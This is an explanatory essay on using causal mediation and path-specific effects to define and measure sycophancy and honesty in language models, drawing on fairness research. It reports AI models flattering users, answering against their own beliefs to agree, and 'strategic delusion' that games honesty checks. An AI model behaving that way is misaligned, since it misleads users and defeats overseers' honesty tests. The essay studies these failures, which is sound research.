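# Path-specific causal effects as a formal specification of model honesty

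## Sycophancy, honesty and the causal vocabulary

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is sycophantic when its answer shifts toward what the user believes or wants by more than the user's statement warrants. Suppose a user asks which lake is deeper, (A) Tanganyika or (B) Malawi, and adds, "I think it's B." The user is wrong, since Tanganyika is about twice as deep. The model answers A without the remark but B with it.

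That looks like a failure of honesty, but it is hard to say exactly where the failure lies. People's opinions are often good evidence, and a model that ignored all of them would be a poor assistant. Statisticians use causal models to separate the routes by which one thing affects another, and these models offer one way to distinguish honest from dishonest uses of people's opinions.

The remark comes from a standard kind of test. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a weakly worded wrong opinion to a factual question could cut a model's accuracy by up to 27%. It defined sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. As *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out, researchers have since applied the word to other behavior, including endorsing a user's conduct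 in a quarrel and supporting the user's politics. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives a tighter definition for factual claims like the one about the lakes: the model's expressed support for a claim follows the user's apparent stance beyond what any new evidence in the user's message justifies. Applying this definition requires first deciding how much the message should change the model's support for the claim.

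In the best-known real case, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched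 the update anyway.

Sycophancy can do harm even when the model produces nothing false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people try to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further sequences. The rule was that all the numbers are even. When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to choose valid sequences that also fitted the participant's current guess, 8.4% found it, and 5.9% found it with an unmodified chatbot. Participants in the last two groups nevertheless grew more confident.

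### Honesty, truthfulness and belief

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if it states only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system can still state falsehoods if its beliefs are wrong. Suppose A is true, B is false, and the user suggests B. A model that believes A but answers B to please the user is neither honest nor truthful. If the suggestion persuades the model and it answers B, it is honest but mistaken. If the user instead suggests A, a model that believes B but answers A to agree with the user is truthful but dishonest.

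Evans and colleagues would rather see society enforce truthfulness than honesty. An outsider can check a statement against the world more easily than against a belief, and a rule about honesty alone leaves a loophole that they call strategic delusion. Suppose training rewards agreement with users and also penalises any gap between statement and belief. A model can satisfy both demands by coming to believe whatever the user believes, at least for the length of the conversation. It would then agree with a user who wrongly thinks Malawi is deeper, and it would pass every honesty check. Whatever one's view of machine minds, I think that a requirement that only compares the answer with the belief is too weak, and that something must also constrain how the belief arose.

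"Belief" can have a modest meaning here. Evans and colleagues require only that the beliefs we ascribe to a system predict its behaviour where it acts competently, and correspond naturally to the computations that cause that behaviour. On a purely behavioural reading, a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently under neutral questioning, which is roughly how the MASK honesty benchmark elicits beliefs. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats a model's stated probabilities as behavioural commitments and assumes nothing about inner states. The definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) is already causal: an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false.

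Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, considered behaviour too weak a basis for attributing beliefs to a language model, partly because nobody can pay a model to bet on its opinions. They proposed looking inside the model for a representation of truth that it uses in deciding what to output, and set four criteria for that representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Newer results make inferring beliefs from behaviour look more promising than it did then. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, including screening patients for kidney disease, and framed the request in 16 different ways for each case. They inferred a single number, the degree of belief, from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the withheld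 replies correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

Neutral questioning reveals only what the model believes when the user has expressed no view, whereas the strategic-delusion problem concerns what the model believes after reading the user's remark.

### Why accuracy and changed answers are the wrong measures

A model can be right to revise its answer after a user's remark even when the revision makes the answer less accurate. Suppose the correct answer is A and the user suggests B. Under neutral questioning the model gives A a probability of 60%, and users who volunteer an opinion about lakes are right 80% of the time. The odds start at 3 to 2 in favour of A, and the user's remark multiplies them by 1 to 4, which leaves 3 to 8, or a probability of 73% for B. The model should therefore switch to B, even though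 B is wrong. Requiring that the remark never make the answer less accurate would be simpler, but it would forbid this switch. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, accordingly judge a revision by the support available when the model makes it, not by whether it turns out to be correct.

A sycophantic model also scores well on accuracy whenever its users are right, because it repeats their correct opinions. And accuracy gives no guidance on moral or uncertain questions, which, as Atwell and colleagues note, often have no agreed answer to score against.

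Counting how often the remark changes the answer is no better a measure of sycophancy. If the model had started at 99% for A, the same remark from the same user would have lowered that to 96%, and the model should have kept its answer. The remark justifies a switch in one case but not the other, and a count of switches doesn't distinguish between them. Botas and colleagues give the example of a patient who changes their mind on hearing a doctor's diagnosis, which is not sycophancy. A count also misses partial changes, such as when a model keeps its answer but hedges it to spare the user's feelings.

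A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on such a count, but users could not correct its mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of change. In "unsupported-yielding", the model drops a correct answer because the user objects without giving a reason. In "rational-updating", it corrects a wrong answer after receiving evidence, such as a reference note showing that Max Bruch, not Tchaikovsky, wrote a violin concerto. Training a small Llama model to resist pressure on a fact-checking task reduced unsupported yielding by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced rational updating by around 50. Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted suggestions far less often than Claude Sonnet 5, both from users (21% against 78%) and from credible sources (27% against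 98%).

These measurements rest on conflicting views of whether a user's opinion is evidence. In their experiments, Ma and colleagues use "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option as a pressure message that carries no new information. Atwell and colleagues hold that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence. Both can be right about different users. "I think it's B" is weak evidence from someone guessing and much stronger evidence from someone who has surveyed both lakes, but a model can't tell from that sentence alone which of them wrote it.

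### The example as a causal graph

What matters, then, is how the remark moved the answer. A structural causal model describes this with a set of variables, an equation for each that computes it from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over background noise, meaning every influence that the equations leave out. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, give an introduction for newcomers. The lake example needs five variables:

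- $Q$, the question, including how misleading it is;
- $S$, the user's statement, which is 1 if the user adds "I think it's B" and 0 if the user offers no opinion;
- $M$, the model's belief after reading the whole prompt;
- $T$, the tendency to please, a pull toward agreeing with the user;
- $Y$, the answer.

An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the arrows form a directed graph. Here $Q$ has arrows to $S$ and $M$, because a misleading question can mislead both the user and the model. $S$ has arrows to $M$ and $T$, which each have an arrow to $Y$. The user's statement therefore affects the answer along two paths, $S \to M \to Y$ through belief and $S \to T \to Y$ through the tendency to please. $M$ and $T$ are mediators, meaning that one variable affects another through them.

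The name of $T$ should not suggest that the model has wishes or that the tendency's origin is known. Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to human raters, who tend to prefer replies that match their views. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that it arises mainly earlier, when developers train the model on raw text and example replies. The graph is compatible with either account.

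Simple structural equations show what the two paths can do. Measure belief in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means even odds, positive numbers favour B, and independent pieces of evidence add up. Leaving out the noise, let

$$M = q + eS, \qquad T = kS, \qquad Y = \text{B if } M + T > 0, \text{ otherwise A.}$$

$q$ is the log-odds of B that the question alone produces, $e$ is the weight the model gives the remark as evidence, and $k$ is the strength of the model's tendency to agree. We set $q = -1.5$, which gives B a probability of 18%, and compare two invented models.

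| | Belief in B without the remark | Belief in B with the remark | Pull to agree | Answer with the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing model ($e = 0.5$, $k = 2$) | 18% | 27% | 2 | B |
| Credulous model ($e = 2$, $k = 0$) | 18% | 62% | 0 | B |

Both models answer A without the remark and B with it, so their answers to these two prompts don't distinguish them. But the pleasing model asserts B while considering it unlikely, whereas the credulous model believes B. Whether the credulous model is sycophantic depends on how reliable the user is. A weight of 2 is appropriate for a user who is right 88% of the time. For a user who is right 62% of the time, the appropriate weight is about 0.5, so the credulous model has shifted its belief much too far.

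An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves all the other equations as they are. The notation $do(S = 1)$ means setting $S$ to 1, which differs from observing that $S = 1$. Kaddour and colleagues explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler. You can infer something about the season from seeing that the sprinkler is on, but not from turning it on yourself.

In the lake example the difference matters because $Q$ is a confounder, a common cause of the user's statement and the model's answer. Suppose that users' remarks have no effect on a model and that half of all questions are misleading. On misleading questions, users say B 60% of the time, and the model independently answers B 60% of the time. On plain questions, both figures are 10%. In a log of these conversations, the model answers B 53% of the time when the user said B and 25% of the time otherwise, so it looks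 sycophantic even though the remarks don't affect its answers. If an experimenter instead decides by coin toss which prompts contain the remark, the model answers B 35% of the time with or without it.

A counterfactual is about one conversation that has already happened. If the user said B and the model answered B, the counterfactual is what the model would have answered had the user offered no opinion. To compute it, we infer the background noise from what happened, change $S$, and solve the equations again with the same noise. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the noise held fixed includes those random draws. An intervention instead predicts what happens across new draws.

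One could use this vocabulary to require that the remark have no effect on the answer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) come close to that in *CAUSM*, which they describe as the first work to analyse sycophancy with structural causal models. They divide the prompt into a part that expresses the user's preference and a part that encodes general knowledge. They then adjust the model's internal weighting, with a penalty that grows when changes to the preference part alter how well the model predicts the target answer. They warn that overly strict limits on user input could undermine legitimate interactions, but the penalty does not distinguish between remarks that worked as evidence and remarks that worked as pressure.

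A finer requirement would permit influence through the model's beliefs and forbid influence through its tendency to please. Research on algorithmic fairness has produced similar requirements for decisions about people, which allow a characteristic such as sex to affect a decision along some paths but not others. The pleasing model would fail such a test, but the credulous model might pass, because the excessive influence on its answers runs through belief, which the requirement permits. It is therefore unclear whether a condition on paths can express "moved by evidence, not by the wish to please".

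## Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

A rule that permits influence along one path and forbids it along another requires a measure of the influence along each path. Statisticians call the study of such measures mediation analysis and developed it largely for medicine and the social sciences.

We return to the lake question in a simpler form. An experimenter runs the model many times, tossing a coin each time to decide whether the prompt contains "I think it's B". As before, $S$ is 1 with the remark and 0 without it. We now treat belief as binary, with $M = 1$ if the model considers B more likely than A and $M = 0$ if not. A model that samples its reasoning before answering can reach different beliefs in different runs. $Y$ is 1 if the model answers B. We leave the tendency to please out of the graph for now and use a single arrow $S \to Y$ to represent all routes that bypass belief.

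Suppose the model believes B in 10% of runs without the remark and in 30% with it. Its chance of answering B depends on both the remark and the belief (all these figures are invented):

| | Does not believe B ($M = 0$) | Believes B ($M = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| No remark ($S = 0$) | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Remark ($S = 1$) | 0.40 | 0.95 |

### Effects with one mediator

$Y(s)$ is the answer the model would give if we set $S$ to $s$, $M(s)$ is the belief it would then have, and $Y(s, m)$ is the answer it would give if we set $S$ to $s$ and $M$ to $m$. $E$ is the average over runs, which here is the share of runs in which the model answers B.

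The total effect lets the remark work along every path:

$$TE = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)].$$

With the remark, the model answers B in $0.70 \times 0.40 + 0.30 \times 0.95 = 0.565$ of runs. Without it, the share is $0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.135$. The total effect is therefore 0.43.

The controlled direct effect is the effect of the remark when we force the belief to the same value $m$ in every run:

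$$CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] - E[Y(0, m)].$$

The controlled direct effect is 0.35 if we fix the model's belief so that it does not believe B, and 0.05 if we fix it so that it does. Neither number describes the model without this intervention, because whether it believes B varies from run to run.

The natural direct effect keeps that variation. We add the remark but let the belief in each run stay whatever it would have been without the remark:

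$$NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] - E[Y(0)].$$

The term $Y(1, M(0))$ is a nested counterfactual that sets $S$ to 1 on the direct path to the answer and simultaneously to 0 on the path through belief.

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses an example to explain why this quantity is useful. Suppose a drug causes headaches, so patients take more aspirin, which also affects the disease. The manufacturer finds a way to remove the headaches and wants to know whether the drug will still work. Fixing everyone's aspirin at one dose would not answer the question, because patients will still take different amounts for other reasons. Removing the headaches disables a mechanism without fixing the value of any variable. How the model would answer if the remark did not change its beliefs is the same kind of question.

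The natural direct effect can be zero when the controlled direct effect is not. In Pearl's example, a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient would take no aspirin without treatment. Holding aspirin at a positive dose gives a nonzero controlled direct effect.

For the path through belief, we can leave the remark out and give the model the belief it would have had with the remark. This is the pure indirect effect:

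$$PIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] - E[Y(0)].$$

Or we can leave the remark in and ask how much of the shift depends on the change in belief. This is the total indirect effect:

$$TIE = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(1, M(0))].$$

Neither has a controlled version. Holding $M$ constant blocks the path through belief and leaves the direct path open. We can't do the reverse, because the direct path is a single arrow with no variable on it to hold constant. Holding $S$ constant would block the direct path, but then nothing would change at all. Pearl notes that people had therefore thought the concept of an indirect effect had no practical meaning, and he cites his own earlier book as an example. One way around this is to put the tendency to please, $T$, back on the direct path in the graph and hold it constant, so that the remark acts only through belief. But an experimenter who controls only the prompt cannot set $T$.

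The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Robins and Greenland defined these effects in 1992 and called the natural direct effect "pure", as *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) recounts. Pearl later replaced "pure" with "natural". His natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect, but *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses the same term for the total indirect effect. In the lake example, the two definitions give 0.17 and 0.11.

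### The mediation formula

Nobody can read $Y(1, M(0))$ off a log of conversations, because in any one run the model either saw the remark or did not. The mediation formula computes its average from ordinary data:

$$E[Y(1, M(0))] = \sum_m E[Y \mid S = 1, M = m]\; P(M = m \mid S = 0).$$

To derive it, sort the runs by the belief $M(0)$ that the model would have had without the remark. The average we want is then

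$$\sum_m E[Y(1, m) \mid M(0) = m]\; P(M(0) = m).$$

Runs without the remark supply the probabilities $P(M(0) = m)$. The conditional average is the difficulty, since it combines an answer given with the remark and a belief held without it. The formula therefore needs an assumption called cross-world independence: for every $m$,

$$Y(1, m) \perp M(0).$$

In words, the belief the model would have had without the remark is independent of the answer it would give with the remark and a given belief. We can then drop the condition $M(0) = m$, which leaves $E[Y(1, m)]$. If nothing besides the remark influences both belief and answer, this is the average answer among runs with the remark and belief $m$.

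The assumption would be false if, for example, the model gave in most readily in the runs where it leaned towards B anyway. Steen and Vansteelandt stress that no data, experimental or otherwise, provide information about this dependence. A structural causal model with independent noise terms implies the assumption, so anyone who adopts such a model accepts it.

In the example, the formula gives $0.90 \times 0.40 + 0.10 \times 0.95 = 0.455$, so the natural direct effect is $0.455 - 0.135 = 0.32$. This is the average of the two controlled direct effects, 0.35 and 0.05, weighted by how often each belief occurs without the remark. Swapping the two prompts gives $E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.70 \times 0.05 + 0.30 \times 0.90 = 0.305$. The pure indirect effect is $0.305 - 0.135 = 0.17$, and the total indirect effect is $0.565 - 0.455 = 0.11$.

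Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, writes that researchers neglected natural effects for nine years after 1992 because no experiment on people could measure them, since nobody can rerun history. With a language model, an experimenter can come closer by running the same question twice with the same random draws and observing both $M(0)$ and $M(1)$. The experimenter still needs a way to put the belief from one run into the other.

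### Why the parts do not add up

The natural direct effect of 0.32 and the pure indirect effect of 0.17 sum to 0.49, which is more than the total effect of 0.43. The four averages show why:

| Share of runs answering B | Belief as without the remark | Belief as with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path as without the remark | 0.135 | 0.305 |
| Direct path as with the remark | 0.455 | 0.565 |

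Adding the remark takes us from the top left to the bottom right. If we switch the direct path first, the steps are 0.32 and 0.11. If we switch belief first, they are 0.17 and 0.26, and the 0.26 is called the total direct effect. Both routes add up to 0.43. Adding 0.32 to 0.17 gives 0.49 instead, because they are the first steps of two different routes.

The size of a step depends on the order because the two paths interact. A model that already believes B answers B 90% of the time, so the remark can add only 5 percentage points. When the model does not believe B, the remark adds 35. The difference is $-0.30$, and the remark raises the share of runs with belief in B by 0.20, which gives $-0.30 \times 0.20 = -0.06$, exactly the discrepancy. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes this mediated interaction in nested counterfactuals. At the level of averages it is

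$$E[Y(1, M(1))] - E[Y(0, M(1))] - E[Y(1, M(0))] + E[Y(0, M(0))].$$

Interaction can also make the sum of the direct and indirect effects smaller than the total effect. In Pearl's invented example, a training programme raises students' exam success by 46 percentage points, partly by getting them to do more homework. The natural direct effect is 32 points and the pure indirect effect is only 3.5. The remaining 10 or so points arise because the programme and homework reinforce each other. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an extreme case, taken from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can do anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works.

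So a statement such as "74% of the shift is sycophancy" is incomplete, even if we assume for now that every change of belief was warranted and only the direct path is sycophantic. The direct path's share is 74% if we divide 0.32 by 0.43, but 60% if we divide 0.26 by 0.43. If a developer stopped the remark from changing the model's beliefs, 74% of the shift would remain. Removing the direct path while leaving belief revision intact would reduce the shift by 60%, from 0.43 to 0.17. For the indirect path, Pearl similarly distinguishes what is owed to mediation from what mediation suffices to explain.

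Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, call the choice between the two decompositions somewhat arbitrary in many contexts, since it amounts to assigning the interaction to one path or the other. In the lake example, averaging the two decompositions gives 0.29 for the direct path and 0.14 for belief, which would make the sycophantic share 67%. Averaging is a convention for dividing the interaction, and more data on the model would not make 67% more correct than 60% or 74%. A developer deciding what to fix would do better to report the effect of the change they are considering.

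When every equation is linear and has no interaction terms, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, and the total effect is the sum over paths. The pure and total versions of the direct and indirect effects then coincide. This is little help here, because a choice between A and B involves a threshold, which produces interaction even when everything upstream is linear.

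### Effects along any set of paths

Direct and indirect effects only separate the routes through one mediator from all the rest. Pearl's 2001 definition of a path-specific effect covers any choice of arrows. Choose the set $g$ of arrows that are to carry the change. For every variable $V$, divide its direct causes into those whose arrow into $V$ belongs to $g$ and those whose arrow does not. Then replace the equation for $V$,

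$$V = f_V(pa_g,\; pa_{\bar g},\; \text{noise}) \quad\text{by}\quad V = f_V(pa_g,\; pa^*_{\bar g},\; \text{noise}),$$

where $pa_g$ are the causes with chosen arrows, $pa_{\bar g}$ are the others, and the star marks the values those others would have had under the reference input, here the prompt without the remark. The path-specific effect is the total effect of $S$ on $Y$ in this modified model. Choosing only $S \to Y$ gives the natural direct effect. Choosing $S \to M$ and $M \to Y$ gives the pure indirect effect.

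An arrow outside $g$ still has an effect, but it carries the value its source variable would have under the baseline treatment. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, illustrate this with the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia that doctors treat with antibiotics. To study harmful interactions between the two drugs, one might ask how AZT would affect survival if antibiotics acted as though the patient had not taken AZT. A patient who would have been on antibiotics without AZT still gets their effect. Avin and colleagues also prove that every path-specific effect, although defined by altering the model, corresponds to a counterfactual formula in the original model.

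With two mediators these formulas become hard to write by inspection. Let us restore the tendency to please, $T$, and add an arrow $T \to M$. It represents the possibility that the pull to agree shapes what the model comes to believe, as in the strategic delusion that worried Evans and colleagues. We keep the arrow $S \to Y$ for any remaining route, such as simply repeating a letter that has just appeared in the prompt. There are now four paths from the remark to the answer:

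- $S \to Y$, repetition;
- $S \to M \to Y$, belief moved by the remark as evidence;
- $S \to T \to Y$, an answer bent to please;
- $S \to T \to M \to Y$, a belief bent to please.

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) gives a recursive rule, credited to Shpitser, for writing the required counterfactual. The rule starts at $Y$ and goes through the direct causes of $Y$.

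1. If the arrow from a cause is not in $g$, enter the reference value: 0 if the cause is $S$ itself, and otherwise the value the cause takes when $S = 0$.
2. If the arrow is in $g$ and the cause is $S$, enter 1.
3. If the arrow is in $g$ and the cause is another variable, leave a blank, move to that variable, and apply the same steps to its own causes.

Take the evidence path, $S \to M \to Y$. At $Y$, the arrows from $S$ and $T$ are not in $g$, so they contribute 0 and $T(0)$, while $M$ gets a blank: $Y(0, T(0), \_)$. At $M$, the arrow from $S$ is in $g$ and contributes 1, and the arrow from $T$ is not and contributes $T(0)$. The blank is therefore $M(1, T(0))$, and the whole counterfactual is

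$$Y\big(0,\; T(0),\; M(1, T(0))\big).$$

This is the answer the model would give if the remark worked only as evidence. Subtracting $Y(0)$ and averaging gives the path-specific effect.

The path $S \to T \to M \to Y$ takes one more round of the rule. $Y$ again receives 0, $T(0)$ and a blank for $M$. $M$ receives 0 from $S$ and a blank for $T$, which the last round fills with $T(1)$. The result is $Y(0, T(0), M(0, T(1)))$. The tendency to please now has two values in one formula, its old value $T(0)$ where it acts on the answer and its new value $T(1)$ where it acts on belief. The formula is well defined, but data may not be enough to determine its value.

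Structural equations make the meaning concrete. Suppose a model always states what it believes, so that only $M$ affects $Y$, and let

$$T = 2S, \qquad M = -1.5 + 0.5S + 0.6T, \qquad Y = \text{B if } M > 0, \text{ otherwise A.}$$

With the remark, $M$ is 0.2 on the log-odds scale, a probability of 55% for B, and the model answers B. If the remark had worked only as evidence, $M$ would have been $-1$, or 27%, and the model would have answered A. If it had worked only by distorting the belief, $M$ would have been $-0.3$, or 43%, and the model would again have answered A. The counterfactual for the evidence path therefore shows that the evidence was not enough to make the model believe B without the pull to agree.

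Neither path changes the answer alone, but together they do. Interaction is therefore as much of a problem here as with one mediator, and there are more ways to divide it among the paths. With four paths, Daniel and colleagues count eight versions of each path's effect, because each of the other three paths can be in its reference state or its new state, which makes 32 effects. Exactly 24 combinations of one version per path add up to the total effect, one for each order of switching on the four paths. Pearl's definition keeps every other path in its reference state, and the effects it yields do not generally add up to the total effect.

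### Effects that cancel

Two paths can also have opposing effects. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* uses a standard example from Hesslow, the contraceptive pill. The pill raises the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood and lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. If the two effects were equally strong, a trial would show no difference in thrombosis between women who took the pill and those who did not, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that the pill has nothing to do with the disease.

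The same can happen with a user's opinion. Suppose that on a different question the model believes B in 80% of runs, but the remark "I think it's B" lowers this to 60%, because the model has learned that people who volunteer a hesitant opinion on such questions have usually fallen for a common mistake. The chances of answering B, given the model's belief and whether the user makes the remark, are the same as before. The model then answers B in $0.20 \times 0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.73$ of runs without the remark, and in $0.40 \times 0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.95 = 0.73$ with it. The total effect is zero, but the natural direct effect is $+0.11$ and the total indirect effect is $-0.11$. The remark makes the model less convinced of B, but the model says B just as often because its tendency to agree with the user offsets the change in belief. A test that compares answer rates with and without the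 remark would miss both effects.

Effects can still cancel after the paths are separated, because each effect so far is an average over runs. Suppose the direct path changes the answer from A to B on 20% of questions and from B to A on another 20%, perhaps because training against flattery has made the model contradict users on some subjects. The natural direct effect averages zero, although something other than belief has changed 40% of the answers. Pearl defines each effect for a single case before averaging. In one run, the natural direct effect is $Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0)$ with the noise held fixed, and it can be $-1$, 0 or 1. A requirement that every answer be honest would need this difference to be zero in every run, which is a much stronger condition than an average of zero. Breaking the results down by subject would reveal the opposing effects in this example, but only because their direction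 depends on the subject.

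## How fairness research separated permitted from forbidden influence

Path-specific effects measure how much influence each path carries, but not whether that influence is acceptable. Researchers on algorithmic fairness have faced that question in decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a university place. They began with a legal test and revised their definitions when they found cases that the existing ones handled badly.

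### A legal test read as a direct effect

In 1996 a US appeals court ruled against Cathy Carson, a white worker, because she had not shown that race was the real reason Bethlehem Steel dismissed her. According to the opinion, in FindLaw's *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, the central question in such a case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had remained the same". The court imagined an employer that keeps black workers who rank in the top quarter of the staff and white workers who rank in the top half. Dismissing a black worker at the 60th percentile would be discrimination, whoever the employer hired next, because a white worker with the same rank would have kept the job.

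Pearl quotes this test and calls his condition for a natural direct effect its literal translation. We change the worker's race and leave their rank and other attributes as they were. If $A$ is race, with actual value $a$, and $C$ is everything else relevant to the job, the test compares the decision $Y(a', C(a))$ with $Y(a)$. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* questions whether this captures US employment law, which also prohibits decisions in which race was only one of several motivating factors.

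The test takes the worker's rank as given. If supervisors rank black workers lower because of their race, an employer who applies the same cut-off to everyone will still pass, because race affects the decision only through rank. An algorithm can pass the same way by not using race as an input.

### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses car insurance to illustrate the problem. In its example, aggressive drivers tend to choose red cars, and so do members of a certain racial group, who are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race but charges more for red cars will overcharge the group.

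Their definition therefore lets a change of race alter everything that race affects. Let $X$ be a person's other features and $\hat Y(a)$ the prediction or decision they would receive with attribute $a$. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with attribute $a$ and features $x$,

$$P(\hat Y(a') = y \mid A = a,\; X = x) = P(\hat Y(a) = y \mid A = a,\; X = x)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every alternative value $a'$. Both sides condition on what we know about the actual person.

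Checking the condition takes the usual three steps for a counterfactual. Suppose a driver's taste for red cars is $X = 2A + U$. Here $A$ is 1 for members of the group, and the background noise $U$ is the driver's aggressiveness, which is the only cause of accidents. Suppose also that a member of the group has $X = 5$.

1. Infer the noise. Since $5 = 2 + U$, the driver's aggressiveness is 3.
2. Change the attribute by setting $A$ to 0.
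3. Recompute. The driver's taste for red cars would have been 3.

A premium proportional to $X$ would fall from 5 units to 3, so it is unfair. A premium proportional to $X - 2A$ is 3 units either way, so it is fair. The insurer has to use race to remove its influence from the choice of car.

The definition applies to each person because, as Kusner and colleagues point out, in an average, discrimination against half of a group could cancel out discrimination in favour of the other half.

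The simplest way to comply is to use only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, but there are often few of these. Kusner and colleagues instead estimated the noise, using data on 21,790 US law students. They subtracted the part of each student's test scores and earlier grades that race and sex predicted, and used the remainder to predict first-year law grades. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables.

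### Berkeley and the case for permitted paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids influence along every path. This may be too strict, and the standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025), the university admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants, yet a study of individual departments found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committee. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

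DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* lists the admission rates for six majors. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to the two least selective ones. We can treat choice of department as the mediator and apply the mediation formula to these figures, assuming that no hidden factor affects both the choice and the decision:

| Share admitted | Departments chosen as by men | Departments chosen as by women |
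|---|---|---|
| Admission rates for men | 45% | 30% |
| Admission rates for women | 52% | 30% |

If the women had kept their choice of departments but the university had treated them as men, it would still have admitted 30% of them, so the natural direct effect is practically zero. If the men had chosen departments as the women did, their admission rate would have fallen from 45% to 30%, a drop equal to the entire gap.

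These admissions still count as unfair under counterfactual fairness. Bhadane and colleagues show that in this setting it implies equal overall admission rates, so the university would have had to offset the effect of women choosing competitive departments. Kusner and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual fairness, judge the higher rejection rate acceptable if applicants control their choice of department. In a supplement, they offer a variant of their definition that lets a predictor use the department an applicant actually chose.

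The department plays the same role as belief does in the lake example, where a rule against the total effect would be too strict for the same reason.

The near-zero direct effect does not show that every department was fair. The least selective department admitted 82% of women and 62% of men, while two others favoured men by 3 or 4 percentage points. These differences happen to cancel when weighted by where women applied. Bhadane and colleagues warn that differences can cancel in this way. They also argue that no one can tell from the data whether the university was fair if hidden factors may have affected both choice of department and admission.

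### Resolving variables and proxies

One way to permit some paths is to label the variables they pass through. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) calls a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Choice of department could be such a variable. The paper describes a sceptic who suspects every path from the attribute to the decision that doesn't pass through a resolving variable, and a decision with any such path shows "unresolved discrimination".

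A benevolent observer accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, such as an applicant's name. A decision $R$ shows no proxy discrimination if intervening on the proxy $P$ makes no difference:

$$P(R \mid do(P = p)) = P(R \mid do(P = p')) \quad \text{for all } p, p'.$$

This condition is easier to test, because an experimenter can change the name on an application but not the applicant's race. It is also weaker. Suppose a feature $X = \alpha A + \beta P + N$, where $A$ is the protected attribute, $P$ is the proxy, and $N$ is noise. Basing the decision on $X - \beta P$ removes the proxy's influence but leaves $\alpha A + N$, which still depends on the protected attribute.

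Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can detect unresolved discrimination in general. They construct two causal models that generate identical data, with unresolved discrimination in only one. A company with complete records of its decisions could therefore still be unable to tell which model describes them.

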